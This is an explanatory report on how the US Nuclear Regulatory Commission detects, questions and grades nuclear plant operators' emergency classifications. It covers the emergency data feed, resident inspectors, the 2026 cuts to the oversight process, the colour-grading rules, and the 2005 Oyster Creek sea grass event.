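Some emergencies hardly show up in the readings. The required lists omit the water level in the pools that hold used fuel. They also omit the plant's electrical supply, so an analyst would have to infer a power failure from its effects, such as stopped pumps. An electrical fire or an armed attack might not change any of the readings at first. Licensees can ask the NRC to add readings for their own plants, and they can describe everything else by telephone.

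The feed also has the same weaknesses as the plant's instruments. If a level gauge has failed, the crew and the NRC may see the same wrong number. The NRC does not treat ERDS as a safety system, and in 1989 it told licensees that the feed would be only as reliable as the equipment that already supplied data to their emergency facilities. An accident that disabled the plant's computer could therefore cut off the feed. The NRC does add another group of engineers, who are not running the plant and may be less attached to the crew's first explanation.

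### The first seventy-five minutes

The timing rules can leave the NRC without readings for more than an hour. Suppose signs of an Alert reach the operators at minute 0 and the licensee takes the full fifteen minutes to declare it. The licensee must notify the state and county by minute 30 and should call the NRC immediately afterward. It must start the data feed as soon as possible, and no later than one hour after the declaration. With good reasons for the delay, it could start the feed at minute 75 and still comply.

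The NRC would have missed 300 sets of readings by minute 75, at one set every fifteen seconds. The licensee does not have to send them later, because the requirement covers only readings once the connection begins. Analysts would see the water level at that point but would have to ask the crew how fast it had been falling. Most licensees can probably connect much sooner. Still, early trends are some of the best evidence of whether the licensee classified the event correctly, and the rule does not guarantee that the NRC will get them during the event.

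A late declaration also delays the feed. If the licensee in this example did not declare the Alert until minute 60, the deadline for starting the feed would move to minute 120. If it wrongly declared an Unusual Event, or declared nothing, it would have no duty to start the feed. ERDS can therefore help the NRC notice that an Alert should be a Site Area Emergency, but it is little help in noticing that an event should have been declared an Alert.

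The NRC cannot open the connection itself. Its computers can only accept or refuse a link that the plant requests, and according to the 2022 guidance, the agency "will never initiate a link to the licensee". If NRC staff suspect an undeclared emergency, they have to ask the licensee to start the feed, or rely on the telephone and on reports from inspectors at the site.

The guidance encourages plants to transmit continuously, so that nobody has to remember to start the feed during an accident. From a plant that does, the NRC would receive readings from before a declaration and from events that the licensee never declared. But the guidance does not require continuous transmission, and it still describes ERDS as a system for use only in emergencies. It gives no count of the plants that transmit continuously.

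The NRC's July 2026 rulemaking could also affect the feed. Appendix E requires plants to have ERDS, while 10 CFR 50.72 sets the one-hour limit for starting it. It is unclear whether an existing plant that switched to Section 50.160 would still have to maintain the feed.

### Should the feed be permanent?

The NRC's published guidance does not compare an emergency feed with a permanent one in any detail, so this account of its reasons relies mostly on the disputes of the 1980s. The most important reason was that the licensee is responsible for running the plant safely, and both the commissioner and Duke Power feared that a data link would draw the NRC into running it too. A permanent feed would make this worse, because if the NRC had a reactor's readings on its screens all day and said nothing about a problem, the licensee could later argue that the agency had seen no cause for concern either.

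Cost and burden also mattered. The NRC was asking plants to volunteer and wanted to keep its demands small, so it built the system around computers they already had. In 1989 some of those computers had no free port, and some were already near full capacity after a reactor shutdown. Security was another concern. The NRC told a member of the public who feared a terrorist attack on the link's hardware that the point was well taken and that it was reviewing the security of all its emergency communications. An always-open connection gives an attacker more time to find a way in, although a link that only carries data out of the plant is easier to protect.

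Somebody would also have to watch a permanent feed to catch an undeclared emergency while it was happening. Readings change during tests and maintenance, and an analyst at headquarters would not always know why. Software could flag unusual values, but if it raised many false alarms, duty officers would spend their time calling plants about routine work.

The case for a permanent feed is that the NRC would no longer depend on the licensee's classification to get the data it needs to check that classification. This dependence is the system's biggest weakness. A permanent feed would also save a busy crew a task and preserve the readings from the start of the event. The technical objections are weaker now that plants have moved from dial-up lines to secure internet connections and the NRC recommends continuous transmission.

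The objection about responsibility is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to watching the data. The NRC could require continuous transmission but look at the readings only after a declaration or when it had another reason for concern. It would then have the early trends without taking on the job of supervising every reactor. Licensees would probably still object that the agency could use the stored readings to second-guess ordinary operating decisions.

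### What the NRC can do if it disagrees

An undated draft of the NRC's *Incident Response Plan* lists classification among the licensee's duties and assigns no one at the NRC to classify a plant's emergency. NRC staff assess the event themselves, but their assessment does not replace the licensee's official classification. If they think the classification is wrong, they have to persuade the licensee or use some other power.

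NRC staff would normally start with questions. A duty officer or an engineer can ask which EAL the licensee used and whether it has considered a particular reading. In a larger response, the NRC can send a senior representative to the licensee's emergency facility to speak with the emergency director. The director does not have to agree, and may have a good reason not to, such as a report from a worker who has just looked at the equipment. But a director who ignores a well-founded question knows that the NRC will review the declaration later.

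The NRC can also talk to the state. Under the draft plan, the agency will have its own view of whether the protective measures are adequate and will be available to discuss it on request. The 2006 directive went a little further by having staff share their recommendation with the licensee and the responsible authorities after finishing their assessment. Talking to the state may be the NRC's most useful option when time is short, because the NRC cannot order an evacuation itself, but the governor can do so without waiting for the licensee to change the emergency class.

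Finally, the NRC can issue an order directing what the licensee does at the plant. The draft plan reserves this for "rare and unusual circumstances". A 1980 presidential reorganization plan lets the Chair take over the Commission's emergency powers. President Carter proposed it after Three Mile Island so that one person could act without waiting for a vote. The Chair can delegate these powers but must follow the Commission's existing policies and report to the other commissioners afterwards.

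The 1980 plan lists "declaring" among the Chair's emergency functions. In the draft response plan, the Chair's declaration triggers the Chair's own emergency powers and is separate from the licensee's choice among the four classes. The Chair might be able to order a licensee to declare a higher class, since the power to direct the response on the site is broad, but the draft plan does not mention such an order. It would probably be quicker for the Chair to advise the state directly and order whatever action the plant needed.

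In October 2005 the Commission allowed a few senior managers to issue orders with immediate effect, including spoken ones, if an imminent security threat leaves no time to invoke the Chair's powers. The managers cannot pass this authority on to their deputies, and they must tell the Chair and the Commission immediately if they use it.

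## What resident inspectors can and cannot check

The licensee usually initiates the telephone report and the data feed. Resident inspectors work at the plant, so they can find out about an event and judge its emergency class even if the licensee has not declared an emergency.

### The post

The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* dates the first trial of resident inspectors to 1974. Residents report to one of the agency's regional offices, where NRC recruits start in a development programme. Every operating plant has at least two residents, including a senior resident inspector who directs any other NRC inspectors on site when an event begins.

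The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* describes resident inspectors' access to the plant as "unfettered", and the regulation on inspections, 10 CFR 50.70, also gives them access to the licensee's records. They can walk into the control room unannounced. However, the NRC's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), the procedure inspectors use when something goes wrong, has them follow the licensee's rules for the "at the controls" area, where operators work the reactor controls. An inspector may need an operator's permission to enter that area and must never demand it. If the crew refuses and the inspector really needs to enter, the inspector takes the request to the licensee's managers and informs NRC managers.

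### Keeping inspectors independent

A resident inspector who works beside a plant's staff for years may start to accept their explanations too easily, or may become hostile to them. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* therefore defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. Residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A manager watches each inspector at work once a year if practicable, and records the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. Managers also consider whether the inspector independently verifies what the licensee says. This is probably the most important habit for checking a declaration.

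Regional managers ask licensees for feedback on how the NRC does its work at their plants. Their feedback can expose an inspector who treats a licensee unfairly, but it also gives inspectors some reason to avoid conflict with the licensee. The manual tells managers to check that a complaint is valid before acting on it.

The NRC also limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. From 1997 to September 2025 the limit was seven years. In 2024 the agency introduced a process for allowing exceptions, but another of its manuals still set a flat limit. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, found that the inconsistency could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. In response, the NRC removed the flat limit and kept the exceptions process.

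The Commission then raised the general limit to ten years. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memorandum that records the decision, gives the reason as "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) points out that the old limit forced inspectors to move house at least every seven years. NRC staff concluded that the agency had enough safeguards to detect a loss of objectivity during the longer tours. That may be right, but the safeguards rely heavily on managers who only occasionally see the inspector at work.

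The NRC bars its employees from holding certain securities. In an earlier report to Congress, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) listed a case in which employees broke that rule.

An inspector's independence also depends on the inspector's supervisor, who can decide not to pursue a concern. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed apparent violations found by inspectors at nuclear plants. It did not substantiate the complaint, and found that the supervisor had sometimes come to agree with an inspector. However, the NRC had issued one of the disputed violations only as an "observation" for the licensee to resolve, and the licensee had not resolved it when the investigation ended. The Inspector General saw no safety concern in the delay, and NRC staff said they would follow it up.

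### When an event begins

Under the NRC's follow-up procedure, an inspector at the plant independently assesses the reactor's condition and reports that assessment to the regional office and headquarters. Usually only one inspector should be in the control room, standing out of the operators' way but with a broad view of the panels.

The inspector starts with a checklist, which the NRC also prints on wallet cards. For a pressurized-water reactor it covers:

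- reactor power, coolant pressure and the state of the turbine;
- electrical power, which the data feed's required readings omit;
- emergency cooling, and how the plant is removing the heat that the fuel still produces after shutdown;
- any release of radioactive material, and any security threat;
- which emergency action levels (EALs) the licensee has declared or is about to declare, and when.

The NRC expects that an inspector on the site can usually collect and verify this information in less than fifteen minutes. The crew also has fifteen minutes to classify the event, so an inspector already in the control room could spot a wrong classification almost as soon as the shift manager announces it.

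The inspector then looks at which EALs the plant could reach next. When the emergency class depends on how soon a repair team will restore power, an inspector who hears the team's reports can make a separate forecast. The inspector is probably less optimistic than the crew but also less familiar with the generators.

Under the procedure, inspectors should not question or distract operators who are responding to an event. An inspector with an urgent concern about plant or operator safety should raise it quickly and quietly with the shift supervisor when this will not interrupt the crew, unless an operator is about to do something dangerous. The procedure does not specify whether a missed declaration is urgent enough. The question can probably wait a few minutes if the reactor is stable and the mistake is between an Unusual Event and an Alert, but waiting would be hard to defend if people nearby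 may need to evacuate.

The NRC also warns inspectors that licensees may take a casual remark as an order. A resident inspector who asks "Have you looked at the containment radiation?" may prompt the right declaration, but the shift manager might defer to an inspector who is wrong. If the two disagree about the emergency class, the inspector can only report the disagreement to the NRC's regional office, and more senior NRC officials can pursue it.

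Once the plant is stable, inspectors confirm that the licensee classified the event properly and notified the NRC, state and county on time. They collect alarm printouts and the automatic record of when equipment operated, read the operators' logs, interview the crew and put together a chronology. Much of the evidence for any later NRC review comes from this work.

### Finding an event that nobody declared

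An event follow-up can start with the licensee's telephone call or with an inspector's own suspicion that the licensee should have reported an event. Inspectors are most likely to notice such an event during their routine work. On an ordinary day, a resident reads the operators' logs, attends some of the licensee's meetings and looks through new condition reports, which plant staff write when they find something wrong.

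Suppose the shift manager in the earlier fire example had never declared the Unusual Event, and the brigade had put the fire out at 02:40. The resident would probably have been asleep, but could read in the log the next morning that an operator reported flames at 02:09. The fire therefore burned for at least thirty-one minutes, longer than the fifteen the EAL allows. The alarm printout would give a separate time for the first sign of trouble. The resident could then ask why the shift manager had not declared.

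The resident might also learn of the same event in a meeting, when a manager explains why a cabinet needs replacing, or from a condition report that describes the damage. But a log entry that reads only "small fire, extinguished" gives no duration, and a condition report exists only if somebody writes one. The resident, who is reading mainly to find broken equipment, also has to think to compare the event with the EALs. Automatic records are harder for a crew to get wrong, but someone has to know which hour to check.

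There is some evidence that routine reading works. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's executive director for operations, reports 972 findings over ten years from the procedure for checking how licensees identify and fix problems, more than from any other procedure. Twelve were White, the second-lowest of four grades of seriousness, and none of these came from the visiting team that examined each licensee's system every two years. NRC staff concluded that inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work or when following up selected issues. The findings cover all kinds of failings, so they do not show how often residents catch a missed emergency.

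Inspectors can also learn of events that a plant is not required to report, as they did when they monitored fuel handling at Palisades. But a pattern of small lapses may be harder to see, because the NRC tells managers to make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. For example, a resident might notice one slightly late notification without counting the five earlier ones that were also late.

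If the NRC finds a missed declaration the next morning, it can hold the licensee to account and correct whatever went wrong, but by then it is too late to warn anyone.

### Nights, weekends and empty posts

A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of the 168 hours in a week. Two residents who each worked 40 hours and never overlapped would cover about 48%. But their hours overlap a good deal, and they take holidays and inspect other sites, so many events begin with no inspector at the plant. The share of events that begin this way may be a little lower than the hours suggest, because some events start during maintenance or tests, which plants often schedule for the working day.

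Resident inspectors live near the plant, but a crew that classifies an event within fifteen minutes will often have finished before they arrive. Until an inspector is available, the NRC's headquarters operations officer must do the initial follow-up by telephone.

Vacancies make the gap worse. In an audit based on figures from October 2013, the NRC Office of the Inspector General counted about 148 resident inspectors at 67 nuclear facilities, or 2.2 per facility. The office found that the NRC generally gave them enough support to do their jobs, although the inspectors felt that help from headquarters and regional offices was sometimes inconsistent.

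The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a commentary on that audit, is less reassuring about how the NRC used its inspectors' training. It describes a new graduate who did very well in courses on boiling-water reactors and was promptly posted to a pressurized-water reactor, even though the training centre was then teaching a course on that type. One anecdote cannot show how common such postings were, but a resident learning an unfamiliar reactor would probably be slower to notice that a crew had misread it.

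More recent figures cover the whole agency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) warned that slow hiring was prolonging vacancies while a third of NRC staff were already eligible to retire. At a Commission meeting in 2025, NRC staff reported an attrition rate of about 10.8% for the year and a hiring freeze with few exceptions. At least two of the three vacancies advertised by early June were for the resident programme, so the agency was evidently trying to protect it. The NRC has also opened applications to people with a background in the physical sciences as well as engineers.

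### The March 2026 revision

The NRC inspects and rates plants under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000. Every plant receives baseline inspections, whatever its record. On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved the largest changes to the process since it began. The NRC (2026) said that each operating plant would keep at least two resident inspectors and that baseline inspection hours would fall by an estimated 38%.

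King gives the hours for each area, using a site with two pressurized-water reactors as the standard case.

| Baseline inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | -30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | -56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | -36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | -48% |
| Performance indicators, problem-solving and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | -49% |
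| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | -38% |

The Commission changed the staff's plan before approving it. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the decision. The Commission moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. It also kept a team inspection of licensees' systems for fixing problems, which the staff had wanted to drop from the baseline. According to Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the first change removes about 117 hours a year and the second restores 35. If the NRC does not use the difference for other baseline inspections, the total cut would be about 42%, although the agency has continued to say 38%.

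Residents lose five separate procedures, which cover flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance effectiveness, plant modifications, and the verification of performance indicators (the statistics that licensees report to the NRC). The NRC moved the parts of each that it considered important into other procedures. Most of these changes have little to do with classifying emergencies, although a resident who knows the plant's weak equipment will understand an emergency faster.

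Three other changes relate more directly to emergency declarations. The NRC dropped the requirement that residents separately observe operators in the control room each quarter, because residents see them there anyway during other inspections. It will inspect licensees' changes to their EALs every two years instead of every year, so a faulty new threshold could stay in use longer before anyone notices. Under a procedure from the NRC (2026) that took effect on 1 July, residents observe three emergency-preparedness activities every two years, with five to seven hours budgeted for all three. The procedure gives priority to activities that test classification and notification.

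Resident inspectors' baseline work falls by 232 hours a year at each site, about 30% of the total reduction that the staff proposed. Most of the rest comes from visits by regional specialists. The number of residents stays the same, so the time they spend at the plant need not fall by the same amount. King expects them to use some of the freed time to help with engineering, security and other inspections that specialists used to do. They will also provide "surge capacity", which includes covering for absent colleagues and helping to inspect plants with problems.

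That work can take a resident away from their assigned plant. A 2025 NRC staff paper notes that residents could inspect other facilities and that the NRC would bill those facilities for the time, which saves money for the assigned plant's licensee. A plant with two assigned residents could therefore get somewhat less of their time.

### The case for the cuts, and the objections

The NRC argues that plants have improved much faster than inspection hours have fallen. Baseline inspection took about 2,165 hours a year at each site in 2000 and 2,012 in the programme the staff reviewed. Over the same period, the yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that make core damage more likely) fell by about 60%. Reactors have shut down unexpectedly about half as often since 2020 as in the first five years of the oversight process. Inspectors have averaged about 70% fewer findings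 more serious than Green a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014, partly because the NRC changed how it grades security failings.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that some areas took up many inspection hours and yielded very few findings or safety benefits. The agency was also under political pressure. Congress had told it in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to look for efficiencies, and the president had told it in Executive Order 14300 to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactors.

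These figures are good evidence that the equipment is more reliable, but much weaker evidence about whether crews classify events correctly. When a plant has fewer accidents, its crew gets less practice and the NRC has fewer real declarations to check. The trend could therefore justify fewer inspection hours on pumps without justifying fewer on emergency preparedness, which took the largest percentage cut. However, King reports that inspectors had found no significant problems in the emergency-preparedness areas they will now visit less often.

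The staff acknowledged that under their plan, inspectors without large teams may miss hidden faults and take longer to notice that a plant is getting worse. In *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved most of the plan but worried about the extra burden on residents. The commissioner also warned that making several changes at once could turn a process meant to find problems early into one that reacts to them, and would make the NRC rely more on licensees to find their own faults.

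Marzano got part of what he wanted. The Commission kept a smaller version of the problem-solving team and ordered training for residents in their new work. But it chose to inspect engineering every three years, not annually as he had supported. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, Chairman Nieh pressed for the three-year interval because inspectors could sample engineering work in other inspections.

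Another dispute concerned what inspectors document. The Commission raised the threshold for a documented finding, so public reports will contain fewer failings of very low significance, though licensees must still correct them. The official who signed for the NRC's Region III objected to the new threshold and refused to concur with the staff paper. The agency has not published the objection. Supporters of the change can point out that the number of Green findings differed widely between regions under the old threshold, most of all in 2013, the year the Government Accountability Office published an analysis of regional differences. For emergency preparedness, inspectors will now generally document a finding only if the failing had some actual effect on the licensee's ability to carry out its most important functions. Classification is one of those functions, so inspectors should still document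 a serious failure to classify, but smaller lapses may appear in public reports less often.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that inspection reports varied across all four regions in how fully they listed the documents that inspectors had critically reviewed. An outsider might therefore be unable to tell from a report whether the inspector had looked at the logs for a particular night. The NRC trained inspectors in every region in June 2025 and plans to define "critically reviewed" more clearly.

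NRC staff aim to finish assessing the revised process by December 2028, and the Commission has told them to adjust inspections if safety performance declines significantly. The promise of two resident inspectors covers only today's large reactors. According to King, the agency is still deciding whether the next generation of reactors needs any.

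## How the NRC reviews a declaration after the event

If the NRC's review after an event shows that the licensee declared the wrong class or declared too late, the agency can make the licensee fix the cause. The review also helps the agency decide how closely to watch the plant afterwards.

### Reporting a missed declaration

Suppose the shift manager in the earlier fire example declared nothing, and at 08:00 the next morning the resident inspector asks about the log entry. The licensee checks its chart and agrees at 08:40 that the fire met the emergency action level (EAL) for an Unusual Event at 02:24. The brigade had put the fire out at 02:40, so there is no longer an emergency to declare.

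Under the NRC's event report guidelines (NUREG-1022), the licensee should telephone the Operations Center within one hour of discovering the missed declaration, by 09:40 in this example. It does not have to declare the Unusual Event. Licensees used to declare the class, end it immediately and then make the usual calls, but NRC staff consider the telephone report enough. If the licensee reported the event at the time but under the wrong class, it updates that report. The licensee tells the state and county in whatever way it has agreed with them.

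This is sensible, because a formal declaration would alert officials to an emergency that no longer exists. The exception applies only when the condition has passed, so a licensee that finds at 08:40 that a fire is still burning has to declare the class that applies now.

The one-hour reporting limit starts when the licensee discovers that the plant crossed an emergency action level (EAL), which gives the licensee some room. It won't discover this if it never compares its logs with its EALs, or if it honestly believes the plant stayed within them. A question from an inspector makes it harder to avoid checking or to keep that belief. In its 2026 procedure for grading emergency-preparedness failings, the NRC expects the licensee to report "as soon as possible but within 1 hour of identification". The 2015 edition included only the one-hour limit.

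### The written report

For many significant events, 10 CFR 50.73 also requires the licensee to send the NRC a written report within sixty days of discovery. The report describes the sequence of events, the causes (including any human errors), the consequences for safety, the corrective actions and any similar past events. It is public, and is often the fullest account outsiders get from the licensee.

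Neither an emergency declaration nor a missed one is on the list of events that require a written report. The list covers what happened at the plant, such as an automatic reactor shutdown. A serious missed declaration would probably involve an event that is on the list, but if a plant failed to declare an Unusual Event for a small fire, the only records might be the telephone report and a paragraph from an inspector.

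### How large a follow-up

Resident inspectors handle most events as part of their normal work. For more serious events the NRC has three larger kinds of inspection:

- a special inspection, usually by a small team from the regional office;
- an augmented inspection team, which adds specialists from headquarters or other regions;
- an incident investigation team, for the most serious events, which reports to the agency's top staff official so that the people who supervised the plant do not also run the investigation.

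NRC managers decide how large an inspection to run partly by estimating how much the event raised the chance of core damage. They also consider whether the plant lost a safety function, whether other plants might share the fault and whether the operators performed badly. A wrong emergency class could count as poor performance, but the core damage estimate covers only the danger from the reactor, not what officials outside the plant were told. A crew that badly misclassifies a mild event may therefore face only a small inspection.

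The NRC carries out another kind of inspection after it grades a failing above Green. *Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station*, a 2016 NRC report on a plant in New Jersey, gives a simple example in its opening letter. One White finding had put the plant in a group that needed extra attention, so the NRC carried out its supplemental inspection for "One or Two White Inputs" to check that the licensee had understood the cause of the failing and dealt with it.

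White findings are unusual. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted more than 4,000 inspection findings of all kinds between 2001 and its 2006 report, nearly all of low significance. Even so, the NRC had placed 79 of the 103 plants under increased oversight for some period, so a licensee could not assume it would avoid extra inspections.

### From a failing to a colour

The NRC's current procedure for grading emergency preparedness, Appendix B of Inspection Manual Chapter 0609, took effect on 18 May 2026. When a crew uses the emergency plan in a real emergency, the NRC treats the probability of the accident as 1 because it has already happened. Inspectors therefore do not estimate how likely the accident was, as they might when grading a faulty pump.

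The procedure distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a failure to implement, the licensee had an adequate plan but did not carry it out during a real event. In a failure to comply, the preparations were inadequate, for example because a threshold was wrong or too few trained people were on shift. Inspectors usually find failures to comply when no emergency is in progress.

For a real event, the inspector goes through these steps:

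1. The inspector identifies the requirement that the licensee failed to meet.
2. The inspector decides whether the error actually defeated part of the emergency plan.
3. The inspector works out which class should have applied and compares it with the class the licensee declared.
4. If the licensee declared too high a class, the inspector grades the error by what public officials did in response. In other cases, the inspector uses a chart based on the correct class and the part of the plan that failed.
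5. If a poor procedure or poor training caused the error, the inspector also grades it as a failure to comply, and the NRC uses whichever grade is more serious.
6. The inspector explains the grade in the inspection report.

At the second step, the inspector treats many errors as minor and describes them to the licensee as opportunities for improvement. If engineers misdiagnose an accident and a colleague's check corrects them in time, the plan has worked. A wrong time on a notification form may not matter either, although the licensee could lose a point for the same error in a drill.

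One missed declaration can cause several other failures. For example, a licensee that declares an Unusual Event instead of an Alert may not call in its extra emergency staff. The inspector lists these consequences in the report, but the NRC grades only the wrong classification, because the licensee made only one mistake. If something else contributed to a second failure, the NRC may grade that failure separately.

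### Declaring too low a class

When a licensee under-classifies an emergency, the inspector grades the failure by the class the licensee should have declared. If the NRC used the declared class instead, a licensee could reduce the grade for missing a General Emergency by calling it an Alert.

The correct class then combines with the part of the plan that failed. The NRC regards four of its sixteen planning standards as risk-significant, because they most directly affect what officials tell the public to do. They cover classification, notification, the assessment of radiation doses and protective actions for the public. The NRC set these grades for real events in the 2015 edition:

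| Class that should have applied | Failure in a risk-significant standard, such as classification | Failure in another planning standard |
|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Red | Yellow |
| Site Area Emergency | Yellow | White |
| Alert | White | Green |
| Unusual Event | Green | Green |

In the 2026 edition, the NRC still grades real events by the emergency class and by whether the standard is risk-significant. However, it now reviews every grade for mitigating factors, and inspectors must consult a headquarters branch about any grade above Green. The colours in the table are best read as starting points under the older rules, and some may have changed.

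Actual harm does not affect this grading. Under the 2015 chart, a licensee that missed a General Emergency would start at Red even if the wind carried the whole release out to sea. I think of a missed General Emergency as a failure of the warning system, whether or not anyone needed the warning.

The 2026 edition also carries out a Commission decision from February 2023. In *Response Sheet*, Commissioner Crowell summarizes the staff proposal behind that decision, which would let findings rise above Green only under the four risk-significant standards and two others, on staffing and emergency facilities, that directly affect how a licensee carries out its plan. For example, the grade for a licensee that no longer has the people its plan assigns to respond around the clock dropped from White in the 2015 edition to Green in the 2026 edition. For real events, the NRC can still consider a higher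 grade under any of the sixteen standards.

### Declaring too high a class

The NRC grades over-classification by its effect on the public. The lowest grade for a real event is Green. If officials took protective action short of evacuation, such as closing schools early or telling people to stay indoors, the grade may be White. If they evacuated the public, it may be Yellow. In 2015 the NRC wrote "is" instead of "may be" for both of these grades, so inspectors now have more discretion.

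Two crews could therefore make the same mistake and receive findings of different colours because one county closed its schools and the other waited. This is a little unfair to the first crew, which had no control over the county's decision. But the harm from over-classification comes mostly from what officials do, and a licensee can find out in advance which local plans call for automatic action. The NRC also makes an exception when the officials' response is clearly inappropriate. If they evacuated the whole planning zone on hearing of an Alert, inspectors would consider a Green finding for the licensee.

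When a shift manager is unsure between two classes, the grades usually favour declaring the higher one. If a plant might be in an Alert or a Site Area Emergency, wrongly choosing the Alert starts at Yellow under the 2015 chart. Wrongly choosing the Site Area Emergency is Green if officials take no protective action, and perhaps White if they close schools. If the choice is between a Site Area Emergency and a General Emergency, wrongly choosing the lower class is Red, while wrongly choosing the higher one is likely Yellow because officials would probably evacuate people. The exception is an Unusual Event, where missing one and declaring one unnecessarily are both Green. Shift managers may not think about these grades when they decide.

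### Delays the NRC excuses

The NRC generally issues no finding when a crew declares late because it put an urgent safety action first, as Appendix E allows. A shift manager who spent twenty minutes restoring cooling water to the core before declaring would have a good reason for the delay, but that reason would not be enough if the county lost its chance to move people before a release.

The inspector also considers whether the licensee could have prevented the delay. If the shift manager declared the emergency late because the only person trained to read an instrument had gone home, the licensee should have foreseen the problem. The NRC would probably treat that as a failure to comply, since any crew on that shift would have been late.

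This leaves much to judgement, and the NRC decides each case on its facts. An explanation that first appears weeks later in a letter from the company deserves more suspicion than one that the crew's logs support.

### When the licensee should have known

The NRC often needs to decide when a licensee discovered a defect in its preparedness. It uses the time when the licensee "knew or should have known" about the defect. If the licensee missed an earlier chance to find it, the NRC counts the first missed chance as the time of discovery.

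Suppose technicians replace a radiation monitor in January, and nobody updates the EAL that refers to its readings. Auditors look at the monitor in March but overlook the mismatch. An operator notices it in June. The NRC could date the discovery to March. Under some of its grading examples, the licensee has a set period, such as seven days, to put a temporary substitute in place. By June the licensee would have missed that deadline by months.

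The inspector considers how easy the defect was to find and how specific any earlier warning was. Warnings can come from tests, log reviews, audits, NRC notices or reports of trouble at other plants. A general notice about radiation monitors would count for less than a condition report that named the faulty threshold. The NRC may decide not to take its normal enforcement action over old design or engineering errors, usually those more than three years old and unrelated to the licensee's present performance. A licensee therefore risks less by looking for old mistakes.

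The NRC grades a faulty EAL by which declaration the fault would have prevented. The finding is Yellow if the fault would have stopped the licensee from declaring a General Emergency for some event, White if another EAL would have led to the right declaration late, and Green if another EAL would have led to it on time. A fault that would have prevented a Site Area Emergency declaration is White at most, and one that affects only the two lower classes is Green. A classification process that cannot meet the fifteen-minute limit is White for the top two classes and Green for the others.

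The NRC does not use the "should have known" test to grade a crew's declaration in a real event or to set the one-hour deadline for reporting a missed declaration.

### Failing to tell the NRC

A licensee that misses a declaration may also fail to make a required report to the NRC. Since a 2014 revision of the procedure, the NRC has handled such failures through what it calls traditional enforcement, in which it assigns the violation a severity level and can impose a fine.

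The NRC's colour ratings measure how much a failing weakened safety at the plant. A late call to the Operations Center may not have affected the reactor or anyone living nearby, so it would be rated Green at most. But the NRC cannot oversee events it never hears about, so it uses traditional enforcement for violations that interfere with its oversight. It also uses traditional enforcement for deliberate violations and those with actual safety consequences.

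The NRC treats a late call to the state or county differently. Notifying those authorities is one of the four risk-significant standards, so the NRC gives a failure a colour grade.

The 2026 text lists late notice to the NRC of a missed declaration as an example of what may deserve an additional finding, although the 2014 change moved reporting failures to traditional enforcement. The two can be consistent, because inspectors may have to assess a failure's significance under the procedure even when the NRC handles the violation through traditional enforcement.

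### Sea grass at Oyster Creek

In the early hours of 6 August 2005, a large amount of sea grass drifted into the cooling water intake at Oyster Creek, which AmerGen then operated. According to the NRC's quarterly inspection report, *Oyster Creek Generating Station* (Bellamy, 2005), the debris partly collapsed the gratings on all three north-side trash racks. It then clogged the moving screens, and the water level in the north intake fell. The operators cut reactor power to 44% and took the affected pumps out of service. The reactor remained stable, and the plant kept its safety systems.

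The plant's EAL chart expressed the intake level as a pressure. It called for an Unusual Event below 0.94 pounds per square inch and an Alert below 0.50. According to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2006), the reading fell below both thresholds between 2:35 and 3:40 a.m. and eventually reached zero.

The operators did not declare either class during that time. The NRC (2006) said in a news release that the licensee declared an Unusual Event at 4:03 a.m., when conditions had already returned to normal, and never declared an Alert. The declaration was therefore one class too low, and it came at least 23 minutes, and possibly as many as 88 minutes, after the reading crossed the Unusual Event threshold.

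This should have been one of the easier classifications, because the crew only had to compare a reading with two thresholds, without forecasting a repair or calculating a leak rate. AmerGen later told the NRC that the shift manager had wrongly assessed whether the emergency plan applied and had not relied solely on the thresholds. The crew had also skipped some applicable steps in the procedure for this kind of event. The shift manager seems to have judged how serious the event was instead of just following the chart.

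Lack of practice is not an obvious explanation. Three days earlier, NRC inspectors had watched an Oyster Creek crew in the simulator handle a reactor shutdown and a relief valve that stuck open. Bellamy reports that the crew's classifications were accurate and timely. But it may have been a different crew, and operators in training probably expect a stuck valve much more than a canal full of sea grass.

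NRC inspectors identified the violation during a follow-up inspection from 25 August to 23 September. On 4 November the agency sent AmerGen its inspection report with a preliminary White grade and offered the company a conference or a written reply. On 10 November AmerGen told the NRC that it could not contest the finding and declined the conference. On 9 December it sent its account of the causes and its corrective actions. The corrective actions included more training for operators and emergency staff, and a full-time manager for human performance in operations.

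The NRC made the White grade final on 9 January 2006, five months after the event. Nobody had been at risk from a release. The NRC objected that, without an Alert, AmerGen had not called in its emergency organization to help the operators. If the event had worsened, state and local agencies might also have started their response later. The 2015 chart gives the same grade for failing to classify an Alert. The review of mitigating factors that the NRC now requires would probably not have helped AmerGen much, because the crew had a working chart and did not use it properly.

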